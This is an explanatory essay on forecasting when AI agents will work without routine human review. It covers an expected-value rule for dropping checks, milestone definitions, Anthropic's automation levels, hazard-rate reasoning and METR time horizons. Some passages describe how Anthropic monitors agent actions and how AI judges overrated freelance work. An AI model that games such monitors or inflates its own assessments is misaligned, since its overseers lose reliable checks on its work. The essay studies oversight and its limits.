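# Estimating when AI systems will need little human supervision

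## What it means to stop supervising an AI system

An AI agent is a program, built on a large language model, that carries out a task in many steps, such as writing software, running it, reading the errors and trying again. As of late 2026, agents can work for hours at a time, but people still direct and check most of what they produce. Several groups try to forecast when that will change. Academics survey AI researchers, organisations such as Epoch AI and the AI Futures Project extrapolate from measurements, and AI companies publish figures about their own work. Their estimates differ by decades, partly because they are predicting different events.

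People supervise an AI system when they direct, check or approve its work and have the power to correct or stop it. Work is unsupervised when no person routinely checks its individual steps and outputs, even if someone audits it occasionally and keeps the right to step in. Many arrangements fall between these two.

A company might have an agent maintain its billing software by fixing bugs, updating the libraries the code relies on, and patching security holes. Under step approval, the strictest arrangement, an engineer approves each action, such as opening a file or making an edit, before the agent takes it. Under output review, the agent works alone for an hour or a day, and an engineer reads the finished change before it reaches customers. Under exception review, most changes go live unread, and an engineer looks only when something triggers an alarm, such as a failed test, an edit to the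 code that takes card payments, or a warning from a monitoring program. Under periodic audit, nobody watches for alarms either, but someone reviews fifty changes from the log once a quarter, and the company can still switch the agent off.

A company largely stops supervising an agent when it moves from output review to exception review. Moving from step approval to output review saves engineers a great deal of time, but a person still checks every change before it can do harm, and the engineers' workload still grows in proportion to the agent's output. Under exception review, a mistake that triggers no alarm reaches customers, and the agent's output can grow tenfold without the company hiring another reviewer. Moving from exception review to audits is a smaller change, since most of the work already ships without human review.

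### Able, justified, left alone

People who argue about when AI will "work on its own" are often arguing about separate questions: whether the system could do the job alone, whether people would be justified in letting it, and whether they actually let it. These can become true in any order.

Delivery robots have worked for years without becoming widespread. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation between Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee, Lee recalls seeing a fleet of sidewalk robots that brought students their lunch. They worked fine, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Six years later the company is far bigger, but the robots are still not everywhere. Lee can't say exactly why, but he suspects repairs, the human labour that maintenance takes, and thin margins. He makes a similar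 point about Waymo, whose driverless cars basically work but which will still need years to build enough of them and get regulators' approval.

A company can be justified in leaving an AI system unsupervised before the system can do a person's job, if its failures do little harm. Suppose the billing company sets an agent to look for ways to make its code run faster, and nineteen in twenty attempts fail. This agent can't do a performance engineer's job. But if a good automatic test rejects every version that is slower or produces a different bill, the failures waste only a little computing time, and the company can sensibly let the agent run without an engineer reading them.

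It is worrying if people stop checking before either of the other conditions holds. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* describes a test of AI agents on 240 real freelance projects, in which human evaluators judged whether a paying client would accept the result. On an architecture project, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of the building made with an image generator, but its 3D model of the building was flawed. The evaluators noticed the flaws because they opened the 3D model. A hurried client who looked only at the picture and paid would have stopped supervising without deciding to.

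It is realistic to assume that teams supervising AI will be in a hurry. *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, an article in The Next Web, reports that by mid-2026 the AI company Anthropic had found that human code review was the constraint on its software work, because its model Claude wrote code faster than people could read it. A team in that position has a strong reason to read less carefully, even if the code has not improved.

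Even a system's ability is hard to judge from test scores. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises a November 2026 trial in which the institute gave six models real tasks from its staff's work. None met its standard for an employee, including the two models ranked highest on Epoch's own index of AI capabilities.

### When a check pays for itself

Whether a company would be justified in dropping a check is, to a first approximation, a problem in expected value. Let p be the chance that a piece of work contains a failure, q the share of failures that the supervisor catches, L the loss when a failure gets through, and c the cost of checking. Without the check, the company expects to lose p × L on each piece of work. With it, the company pays c and still loses p × (1 − q) × L to the failures that the supervisor misses. The difference between the two is p × q × L − c, so supervision pays when

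p × q × L > c.

(Strictly, L should be net of whatever it costs to repair a failure that the supervisor does catch.)

Suppose an engineer catches 80% of faulty changes, so q = 0.8, and reading one change takes half an hour and costs $60. A faulty change to the billing software costs $2,000 in refunds and staff time. If 5% of changes have a fault, review is worth 0.05 × 0.8 × $2,000 = $80 per change, which is more than it costs, so the company should keep it. If the agent improves until only 2% have a fault, review is worth $32 per change, and the company should drop it. Review breaks even at a failure rate of 3.75%.

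Suppose a failure in the code that moves money between bank accounts costs $1 million. At a failure rate of 0.01%, or one in ten thousand changes, review is worth 0.0001 × 0.8 × $1,000,000 = $80, the same as in the first case, so the company should keep it. Review stops being worth its $60 cost only when the agent fails less than once in about 13,300 changes. This threshold is five hundred times stricter than the one for ordinary changes, even though the agent, the reviewer and the cost of review are the same. The reliability an AI system needs before it can be left alone therefore depends on the task.

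Rare, large losses also tend to determine whether review is worth its cost. Suppose the company makes 10,000 changes a year, 2% of them cause the $2,000 kind of failure, and one in ten thousand causes the $1 million kind. The 200 ordinary failures cost $400,000 in total, and the one expected large failure costs two and a half times that. A manager who looked only at the ordinary failures would value review at $32 per change and cancel it. Including the large failure raises the value to $112, assuming the engineer is as good at spotting the large kind, which is far from obvious. The manager could easily go months without seeing a large failure, and it takes a great deal of evidence to show that the rate is as low as one in ten thousand.

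All four quantities are hard to estimate in practice, and p may vary the most within a single job. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents working without human help on the company's own research succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs (the long computations that produce a model), 35% in launching those runs, and 25% in writing the code that serves finished models to users. If a check costs $60 and catches 80% of failures, as above, and every unsuccessful attempt counts as a failure, review is worth paying for once a failure costs more than about $360 for monitoring, $115 for launching, and $100 for the serving code. These thresholds are probably too low, because p should count only the failures that would otherwise go unnoticed, and a failure is usually obvious when an agent gets stuck and stops. But the failure rates are high enough that, even after a fair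 amount of correction, letting these agents do all three kinds of work unsupervised would be a mistake on most tasks of any consequence.

The catch rate q matters because the obvious way to save money is to have another AI system do the checking, which lowers c enormously. But The Decoder reports that AI judges in the freelance test scored the work far too high. The automatic judge's score was almost three times too high for GPT-5.5 and about two and a half times too high for Anthropic's Opus 4.8. The Center for AI Safety, whose evaluators ran the test, attributes this to the judges having the same weakness as the workers. It says that seeing what is wrong with a 3D model requires opening it in professional software and using that software properly, which is what current agents do worst. A cheap check with a low q can fail to satisfy p × q × L > c just as an expensive one can, and it is more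 dangerous because the company believes that errors are being caught.

The reviewer's wage is only part of c. When review is the slowest step, each half hour spent on one change also delays all the changes behind it, so c rises as agents get faster. A company can therefore be right, on its own accounts, to stop checking even though its agents have not become more reliable. But if L leaves out the losses that fall on customers or strangers, the company will drop checks that those people would have wanted it to keep.

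The rule also helps explain why exception review is attractive. An automatic filter can tell an edit to a help page from an edit to the payments code, so engineers can spend their time where p × L is large. If all changes looked alike, the rule would favour reading either all of them or none. Any change the filter wrongly marks as low-risk goes out unread, so the safety of exception review depends on the filter. Auditing fifty changes out of thousands won't prevent many failures, but it lets the company estimate the current value of p, which it needs to apply the rule.

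### What forecasters are actually dating

Hardly anyone publishes forecasts of the move from output review to exception review. Forecasters instead predict when AI will reach milestones of ability, and their dates depend heavily on which milestone they choose. Cotra writes on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the time to their median forecast, the date by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened.

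Cotra asks what would happen to a sector's output if all the people in it vanished. Farming output would fall by 100%, because tractors and combine harvesters have multiplied what a farmer can produce but would sit idle without farmers. A sector reaches what Cotra calls adequacy when the loss first drops below 100%, meaning that machines alone can keep it going, however slowly. It reaches parity when removing the AI systems would slow it down more than removing the people, and supremacy when removing the people would increase output. Chess has already reached supremacy. A human with a chess program can draw against another program by deferring to their own program on every move, but the human contributes nothing.

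A sector can reach adequacy while people still supervise its AI systems. Cotra thinks that AI research may already be close to adequacy, and that we might not notice when it gets there, because nobody would bother to hand research over to systems that could barely do it. Unsupervised operation implies adequacy only if the whole sector runs without people, including the people who choose what to work on. One unsupervised billing system does not show that the software industry has reached adequacy.

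Neither parity nor unsupervised operation implies the other. Cotra expects humans to still be better at many important subtasks when parity arrives, and checking could well be one of them. If removing the people would reduce output by 80% and removing the AI systems would reduce it by 90%, that would count as parity, but there would still be an excellent reason to keep the people. Her threshold for "full automation of AI R&D" is stricter. It requires that the leading AI company could fire all its technical staff and its progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%. She admits the number is arbitrary. Even after meeting this threshold, a company in a race might pay a lot to keep technical staff and avoid the remaining slowdown.

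Supremacy, the point at which people lower output merely by taking part, comes closest to unsupervised operation. Every routine human check then reduces production, and a firm that drops its checks will outproduce one that doesn't. A check can still be worth having if it prevents losses that don't show up in output, such as those from a security hole or a system with aims its owners never intended. Unsupervised operation also doesn't require supremacy, since under the rule it can be worth dropping a $60 check long before the engineers become useless.

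Other common milestones include high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and the full automation of labour, which surveys of AI researchers ask about. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines the automated coder in its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*. The superhuman AI researcher (SAR) and top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) appear in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Self-sufficient AI is Cotra's idea. All of these milestones define what systems can do, so at most they imply that unsupervised operation would be possible.

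| Milestone | What has to be true | Relation to unsupervised operation |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Implies that it is possible in every task; does not follow from it |
| Full automation of labour | Machines can take over every occupation, better and more cheaply | Implies that it is possible in every job; does not follow from it |
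| Automated coder | The leading AI company would rather fire its software engineers than give up AI for coding | Neither |
| SAR | An AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Implies that it is possible in AI research; does not follow from it |
| TED-AI | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Implies that it is possible in nearly all cognitive work; does not follow from it |
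| Self-sufficient AI | AI systems and their machines could maintain themselves and multiply with no human labour | Implies that it is possible throughout AI production; does not follow from it |

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labour sound nearly identical, since occupations consist of tasks, but survey respondents have given them very different dates. The surveys ask when such machines would be feasible and tell respondents to ignore adoption. Checking work is also a task, so in a world with HLMI a machine would be a better and cheaper reviewer than a person. Any reason to keep a human reviewer would then have to be something other than skill, such as a legal requirement that a person be responsible, or doubts about whether the reviewing machines' goals match ours.

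The automated coder is a version of parity limited to software engineering. A company can prefer losing its engineers to losing its AI and still be much better off with both, and its researchers would remain to decide what the code is for. SAR sets a higher bar because it compares AI with the best human researchers in the world, and a team of AI systems that outperforms them can evidently do research without people. TED-AI extends this beyond research to what Lifland and colleagues describe as AI that can automate all white-collar work.

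Their forecasts for SAR hold only if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. This condition connects the three questions, because if the companies or their governments decide that they would not be justified in letting AI systems do research unwatched, and slow down for that reason, the ability itself will arrive later.

Self-sufficiency, the most demanding milestone in the table, means in Cotra and Lee's discussion that AI systems could keep repairing their power plants, mining quartz, making chips and increasing in number even if a plague killed every human. A company can leave its billing agent unsupervised decades before that, while electricians and miners are still working. Cotra also proposes weaker versions, such as an AI population that needs a thousand unskilled workers, whom it directs through head-mounted cameras and earpieces. Lee thinks such a society would need something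 more like tens of millions of people, but agrees that something of the kind would be possible in theory a decade or more before full self-sufficiency. The AI in that society would depend completely on human physical labor, even though no human supervised it.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists several things people mean by AI "timelines", including the time until a system has a particular capability, the time until AI has some effect on the physical world, and the time until AI has taken over AI research and humans are "functionally out of the loop". Only the last describes what people do, and it covers a single industry, AI research, which has the best published measurements.

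### Anthropic's automation levels

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (June 2026) proposed a way to track how much of AI research is done by AI systems. O\*NET is a US government database that breaks about a thousand occupations down into tasks. Epoch objected that forecasters want to know about research itself but extrapolate whatever is easy to measure, such as computing power or benchmark scores. So it listed more than sixty tasks at a frontier AI company and rated each from 0 to 5 according to who does the work.

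At level 0 AI adds nothing, and at level 1 it is an occasional convenience. At level 2 it assists, while the human mostly directs the work and reviews everything. At level 3 it "collaborates", doing large parts of the task under close direction, while the human makes the decisions and combines the parts. At level 4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level request, while the human supervises, corrects it and approves the outputs. At level 5 it does the whole task with little or no human involvement. Epoch calls the ratings quite subjective, and warns that some tasks, such as writing memos, may disappear because AI systems may not need to write them to each other.

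Anthropic adopted the scale for its own research, naming the levels AL0 to AL5. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the resulting index as a way for outsiders to see how far AI is building its own successors. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that, as of August 2026, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work is at AL3 or above, and nearly two thirds of the total is at AL3 itself. None is at AL5. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, a system at that level would have to find a problem, devise a solution, then build, test and deploy it, with no human involved at any stage.

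In the billing software example, AL4 corresponds to output review. A person still approves what Claude produces, so all of the 26% is supervised work, and would be even if the figure rose to 100%. Supervision largely stops somewhere between AL4 and AL5, where the scale has no level. If nobody approves a task's outputs but somebody answers its alarms, the task has too little human involvement for AL4 and, on the stricter wording that Mint reports, too much for AL5. This gap is a real weakness for estimating when supervision ends, though the scale is otherwise the best working one available.

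The index is also a self-assessment. Mint reports that Anthropic built it by examining internal records such as Slack messages and other documents. Ratings on Epoch's scale are subjective, so someone else reading the same records might draw the line between "collaborates" and "leads" differently. A constant bias would distort the level more than the direction of change, so the steep rise since February is more believable than the exact figure of 26%. Anthropic says it will bring in outside evaluators to monitor metrics like these.

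The company already practises exception review in another part of the same work. Raj reports that about 30,000 agents are active at once on its most-used internal platform, and an automatic monitor screens every action before the agent carries it out. In August the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A second system checks the records afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, nearly all of it automatic. About fifty of those transcripts reach a person. Both systems look for dangerous behaviour, and whoever approves the output must still judge the quality of the research. A person may well have approved a piece of Claude's work without anyone having looked at the thousands of actions that led to it.

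## Turning a five-to-ten-year horizon into probabilities

Suppose that in December 2026 a manager at the billing company hears that agents will maintain its software without routine checks "in five to ten years". To decide how many engineers to train as reviewers, she wants to know how likely this is by the end of 2031 and by the end of 2036, but the phrase doesn't include either probability.

The speaker might be 80% sure that the date falls inside the range, with the other 20% split evenly between earlier and later. That implies a 10% chance by 2031 and 90% by 2036. But the speaker might mean only that the median lies somewhere in the range, say at seven and a half years. If the chance is the same every year, that implies 37% by 2031 and 60% by 2036. Or the range might contain the mode, the single most likely date. On a curve that peaks at seven and a half years and then trails off over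 many decades, the chances could be as low as 8% and 24%. (I.e. a log-normal curve with a standard deviation of 1 in the logarithm.)

To answer the manager, a forecaster needs a distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible date and to "never". The median is the date at which the running total of those probabilities reaches 50%.

Stated probabilities also let readers check a forecaster's calibration, which is how closely her probabilities match how often the events happen. If she is well calibrated and gives 30% to each of twenty events, about six should happen. A single event is weak evidence about calibration. If companies stop checking their agents in 2030, a forecaster who gave that a 10% chance may have been wrong or just unlucky, and readers would need her record on many other questions to tell which.

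### Hazard rates and long tails

The hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in the next period, given that it has not happened yet. The simplest distribution has the same hazard every year. If the median is ten years away, the yearly hazard h satisfies (1 − h)^10 = 0.5, so h is about 6.7%. The chance within five years is 1 − 0.5^(5/10), or 29%, which leaves 21% for years five to ten. The second figure is lower only because the event may already have happened by then. If five years pass without the event, the chance for the following five years is 29% again.

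That last step is hard to believe, because a forecaster who has waited five years without seeing it happen has learned that the problem is harder than it might have been. Her estimate of the hazard should therefore fall over time, which produces a long tail. Suppose the chance that nothing has happened after t years is 10/(10 + t). The median is still ten years, but the hazard starts at 10% a year and falls to 5% by year ten. Many forecasters prefer a distribution that starts low, peaks after some years, and then tails off.

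| Distribution, each with a median of ten years | Within 5 years | Years 5–10 | Years 10–20 | After year 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 29% | 21% | 25% | 3% |
| Falling hazard, long tail | 33% | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| Hump with a tail (log-normal) | 24% | 26% | 26% | 5% |

So two people with the same median can differ by nine percentage points on the chance that the event happens within five years, and by a factor of more than five on the chance that it is over fifty years away. By comparison, moving the median from ten years to eight, with a constant hazard, raises the five-year chance by six points, from 29% to 35%.

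In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord takes apart a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, for roughly the milestone that the group calls top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI). Its mode was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of success by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. By US presidential term, he gave 28% to the current one, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after that, and 24% to everything later. Dividing each figure by the probability still left gives hazards of 28%, 49% and 35% per term. The hazard rises and then falls, as it does with any hump of this kind. (Kokotajlo has since moved his dates earlier, but the shape is the point here.)

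Ord's own distribution, for AI powerful enough to take over the world if its goals were wrong, is broader still. His median is 2038, with about a one in five chance within five years and an 80% interval from three years to a hundred. A constant hazard with the same median would give an interval from about two years to forty. He told the interviewer Robert Wiblin in August 2026 that he couldn't rule out even the next nine months. He thinks that quoting a single year misleads people, since almost everyone hears "four years" as "between three and five". I think he's right, and the problem is easy to fix by giving the chance for two or three dates.

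Two published probabilities are often enough to estimate the rest of a forecast. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that in February 2026 users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave artificial general intelligence (AGI) a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. AGI is a loose term for AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, though the Metaculus definition also requires some robotics. Counting 2029 as three years away and 2033 as seven, the yearly hazard is nearly constant, at 9.1% up to 2029 and 9.6% afterwards. Continuing at 9.6% a year after 2029 gives about 39% by 2031 and 63% by 2036.

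### Seventy years without success

One way to estimate the hazard is to take the outside view, which means using the track record of similar efforts and ignoring the details of this one. The crudest version uses a rule that the mathematician Laplace devised for the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. It treats each year as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, and assumes at the start that every value of that chance is equally likely. After n years without success, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(n + 2), and the chance of at least one success in the next k years is k/(n + k + 1).

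AI research conventionally dates from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, so n is 70. Laplace's rule gives 5/76, or about 7%, for the next five years, and 10/81, or about 12%, for the next ten.

Davidson (2021) criticised this rule in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Before any research has begun, the rule gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and 91% in the first ten. If a trial is a month rather than a year, the ten-year figure rises to 99%. After seven decades without AGI, this choice hardly matters (840 failed months also give about 7% for the next five years), but the absurdly high starting probabilities still inflate today's estimate.

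Davidson keeps the structure but lets the forecaster choose when serious effort began, what counts as a trial, how likely the first trial was to succeed, and how much each failure should lower the estimate. On his preferred setting for that last choice, a first-trial probability of 1/N becomes 1/(N + n) after n failures. To choose N, he looked at comparable efforts, such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. His eleven examples of such technologies took a median of 75 years. He settled on a first-trial probability between 1/1000 and 1/100, with a central estimate of 1/300, but called all the arguments for this range fairly weak.

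With N = 300, the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4% as of 2021. Updated to the end of 2026, the same calculation gives 1.3% for the next five years and 2.6% for the next ten, far below the probabilities from Laplace's rule.

An obvious objection is that a year of AI research in 1957 isn't the same kind of trial as a year in 2026. If computing power had tripled every year, the latest year would contain twice as much of it as all earlier years combined. Davidson therefore also tried defining a trial as a fixed percentage increase in total researcher-years, or in the computing power used to develop the largest AI systems. He expected both to grow quickly, so many trials would fall in the years before 2036. His central estimate rose from 4% to 8% with researcher-years and to 15% with computing power. He averaged the versions, reserved some probability for AGI being impossible, and arrived at an 8%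 chance of AGI by 2036, with anything from 1% to 18% plausible.

A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a 2022 summary of the method, objected that there is no "first trial" of building AGI, so its probability is meaningless. I don't think this invalidates the method. Davidson argues that forecasters don't have to believe in the trials literally, because the trials produce a distribution over the total effort required, and forecasters can judge directly whether that distribution is sensible. They can also start from the chance of success in the first twenty years and work backwards, and then the size of a trial doesn't matter.

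A more serious limitation is that the method leaves out all evidence about how close AI is. Davidson acknowledged this, and in 2021 he thought it made his near-term figures too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. In late 2026 the omission probably makes them too low. The method ignores, for example, the fact that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's research, so its estimates are only a starting point.

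On the central assumptions, seventy years of failure lower the yearly chance of success only from 1/300 to 1/370, so they are weaker evidence that AGI is far away than people sometimes think. Someone who gives a very low probability of AGI by 2036 must be relying mostly on a belief that AGI was always likely to take centuries, or on evidence that the method leaves out.

### Growth that has to slow down

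The inside view starts from what is driving progress now. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, which 80,000 Hours updated in October 2026, argues mainly that AGI is most likely to arrive while the resources going into AI are growing fastest. The computing power available for AI is tripling every year, and the research workforce is also growing quickly. Neither can keep growing at this rate much beyond 2030, so progress will slow unless AI is good enough by then to sustain it. The chance of AGI arriving in a given year, if it hasn't already, would therefore be high for a few years and low afterwards, so AGI would come either fairly soon or much later.

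Revenue is the easiest part of the premise to check against 2026 figures. Frontier AI companies are taking in about $100 billion a year, and 80,000 Hours reports that this figure has more than tripled annually for over four years and grew faster still in 2026. If it kept tripling each year, it would pass $8 trillion in 2030 and exceed the world's present output in 2033. So growth has to slow within about seven years unless AI has transformed the economy by then, which is the other outcome in the argument.

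Spending on training faces a similar limit. Large technology companies are spending tens of billions of dollars on clusters that could, in 2028, train a model using a hundred times the computing power used for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Another hundredfold increase would cost trillions. AI revenue might pay for it, but only if the growth described above continues for several more years.

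Chips look like a tighter constraint. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures all the leading AI chips, already devotes around half of its most advanced capacity to them, according to 80,000 Hours. Production of AI chips can therefore double only once by taking capacity from phones and other products. With computing power tripling every year, one doubling lasts seven and a half months. Better chip designs and new factories will extend that period considerably, but after that growth depends on how fast TSMC can build.

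Electricity is harder to test because the power needed depends on how quickly chips become more efficient. Suppose a company's largest site draws one gigawatt, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor, and each year's chips do 40% more work per watt. If the site's computing power triples annually, it needs about 21 gigawatts after four years and nearly 450 after eight, which is close to the average consumption of the whole United States. In *AI in 2030* (2025), Epoch AI judged that growth in energy, chips, data and investment could continue to 2030, but listed shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons growth might fall below the trend.

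So the premise is right, at least in that these growth rates can't last into the mid-2030s. I'm less convinced that they will slow around 2030 in particular, since it seems quite possible that the slowdown will come a few years earlier or later.

"Much later" is also too strong, because slower growth in computing power still leaves some chance of success each year. Suppose each equal percentage increase in computing power brings the same chance of success, and growth falls from tripling every year to 30% a year. The hazard then drops to about a quarter of what it was. A hazard of 12% a year for four years and 3% afterwards has a median of ten years, just like the distributions in the table, but it puts 42% of the probability in the first five years and only 8% in the next five. If this curve were right, a manager who heard "ten years" and put off preparing until 2031 would be making a serious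 mistake.

The pattern might not hold. New methods have kept progress going before, as in 2024, when many people thought progress was stalling and companies turned to training models to reason. Automated research could raise the hazard just as chips become scarce. And 80,000 Hours itself thinks most of the obstacles it can identify would delay AGI only into the late 2030s.

A forecaster who finds both views partly convincing should average their probabilities. Giving equal weight to Laplace's rule (7% and 12%) and the front-loaded curve (42% and 50%) yields 24% within five years and 31% within ten. Averaging the medians, 71 years for Laplace's rule and ten for the front-loaded curve, would wrongly give about forty years, when the median of the combined distribution is about 28. The weights should also change over time. If 2031 ends without success, an outcome with a probability of 58% under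 the front-loaded curve and 93% under Laplace's rule, the weight on Laplace's rule should rise from 50% to about 62%. Davidson reweights his own versions this way.

### Multiplying guesses

The event forecast so far is the arrival of a capability. Before the billing company stops reading its agent's changes, three more conditions must hold: the agent must fail rarely enough that checks are no longer worthwhile, the managers must trust it, and regulators, insurers and customers must permit it. Guessing a probability for each of the four conditions and multiplying them may be misleading.

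Say the manager guesses 60% for each condition by 2031. The product is 13%. But multiplying is correct only if each probability after the first assumes that the earlier conditions have been met:

P(all four) = P(capable) × P(reliable, if capable) × P(trusted, if both) × P(permitted, if all three).

These conditional figures should be higher than 60%. If agents can maintain billing software by 2031, AI will have progressed quickly, so its reliability will probably have improved too, and managers will have seen years of good results at other companies. Multiplying 60%, 80%, 80% and 85% gives 33%.

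The chain also assumes only one route to little supervision. But an automatic test that is easy to run can make up for an unreliable agent, and overloaded reviewers may stop reading. If such routes have a 20% chance of succeeding where the main one fails, the total rises to 46%. The manager's 13% resulted largely from how the calculation was set up.

Breaking the problem into finer steps makes this worse, because ten steps at a seemingly generous 90% each give 35%. Leaving out a necessary step, such as getting an insurer to agree, makes the answer too high instead. I'd use a chain mainly to find such steps, and distrust the product unless a direct estimate is near it.

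Davidson also tried chains, in versions where researchers had to achieve several goals to reach AGI. This greatly lowered the chance of success in the early decades but made little difference by 2036, because he assumed nothing about how many goals were already complete, so only one might have remained.

Adding up dates causes an error in the other direction. Suppose each of the four conditions takes a median of two years, can begin only when the previous one is finished, and has a constant hazard. The medians add up to eight years, but the median of the total is about ten and a half, because a delay can run far over its median while it can't fall below zero. Someone who builds a scenario by choosing the most likely next event at every stage will tend to get a date that is too early, for much the same reason. In practice the stages overlap, which shortens the total time.

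### Forecasts that assume no slowdown

A conditional forecast applies only if a stated condition is met. For AI, the most important condition is usually that nobody deliberately slows development. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues forecast, on this condition, that a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would likely arrive in 2027. In the same post they urged the industry to pause, so they clearly don't regard a slowdown as impossible.

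Converting to an unconditional forecast takes two more numbers:

P(event) = P(event, if no slowdown) × P(no slowdown) + P(event, if slowdown) × P(slowdown).

Suppose "likely" means a 60% chance of SAR in 2027 if there is no slowdown, the chance of a slowdown in time to matter is 25%, and a slowdown would cut the chance of SAR in 2027 to 10%. Then the unconditional probability is 0.60 × 0.75 + 0.10 × 0.25, or 47.5%. Including the possibility of a slowdown brings the estimate slightly below 50%, even though nobody's view of the technology has changed. Zvi disagrees with Lifland's team and puts SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but he doesn't condition that number on there being no slowdown. If he did, some of the gap between them could disappear.

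The condition matters less over longer periods. With the constant hazard and a median of ten years, a 30% chance of a slowdown that removes two years of progress lowers the five-year chance from 29% to 26% and the ten-year chance from 50% to 48%. A two-year pause can remove most of the probability from a forecast for 2027 while barely changing one for 2036. The effect of an indefinite ban would not shrink in this way, so it helps to know what kind of slowdown a forecaster has in mind.

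Forecasters get less practice with conditional questions than with ordinary ones. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) explains that prediction markets have been slow to offer them, partly because the market has to refund everyone's money when the condition isn't met. AI forecasting systems will answer conditional questions on request, and they now match or beat top human forecasters on ordinary ones. But when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions.

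A conditional forecast also doesn't measure the effect of a slowdown. Astral Codex Ten distinguishes it from a causal forecast, which estimates what the condition itself would cause. Governments and companies are more likely to slow AI down if it is improving alarmingly fast. AI is therefore more likely to have turned out less impressive in the worlds without a slowdown, so the chance of SAR in those worlds may be lower than it would be if someone simply ruled a slowdown out.

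## What past rates of improvement can predict

Forecasters who want to go beyond base rates need to know how fast AI systems have been improving. Many use METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. A model with a 50% time horizon of one hour succeeds about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled engineer an hour.

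Measuring tasks by how long people need for them puts trivial jobs and day-long ones on the same scale, so it can show a longer trend than an ordinary test can. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) explains that models of different ability can all score 0% on a hard test or 100% on an easy one. Any single test can therefore compare only the models that score in between, and models now pass through that range very quickly.

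### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first collects tasks and times skilled people doing them. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes the two ends of the original collection: 66 single-step tasks that take a software developer one to thirty seconds, and research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. Marcus's *The latest AI scaling graph* describes one of the longer tasks, writing code that matches payments arriving from different time zones and currencies without processing any twice. The specification is 3,000 words long, and human experts took an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes.

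The AI model then attempts each task repeatedly, and a program scores the attempts. METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the results. In the notation of *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), the chance p that a model completes a task is

p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ).

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and p is 50%, so METR can estimate the 50% point even if no task in the suite has exactly that length.

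Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives its 50% horizon as 12 hours, and Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, gives its 80% horizon as one hour. On a logistic curve through these two points, each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about a third, so the model should complete about 65% of four-hour tasks and 32% of 48-hour tasks.

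Finally, METR takes the models that set a record when they came out, plots the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date, and fits a straight line. A straight line on this scale means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time.

People often misread the result as the time an agent can work unattended, an error that *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) warns against. An agent might take twenty minutes on a task that takes a person twelve hours, or two days on a task that an engineer would finish in a morning.

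### Seven months, four months or three

In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and estimated the horizons again. These are some of the results:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74–201 minutes |
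| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170–729 minutes |

The increase is far larger than the intervals, so there is no serious doubt that horizons on these tasks have grown roughly exponentially. Their current growth rate is much less clear, because the estimate depends on which years are included in the fit.

| Models in the fit | Doubling time, first suite | Doubling time, January 2026 suite |
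|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 days (162–223) | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

In months, the right-hand column is about 6.5 (which METR rounds to 7), 4.3 and 2.9. METR reused its old estimates for models from before 2023, so the 197-day figure combines estimates from the two suites. The 89-day figure has no interval and is based on less than two years of releases.

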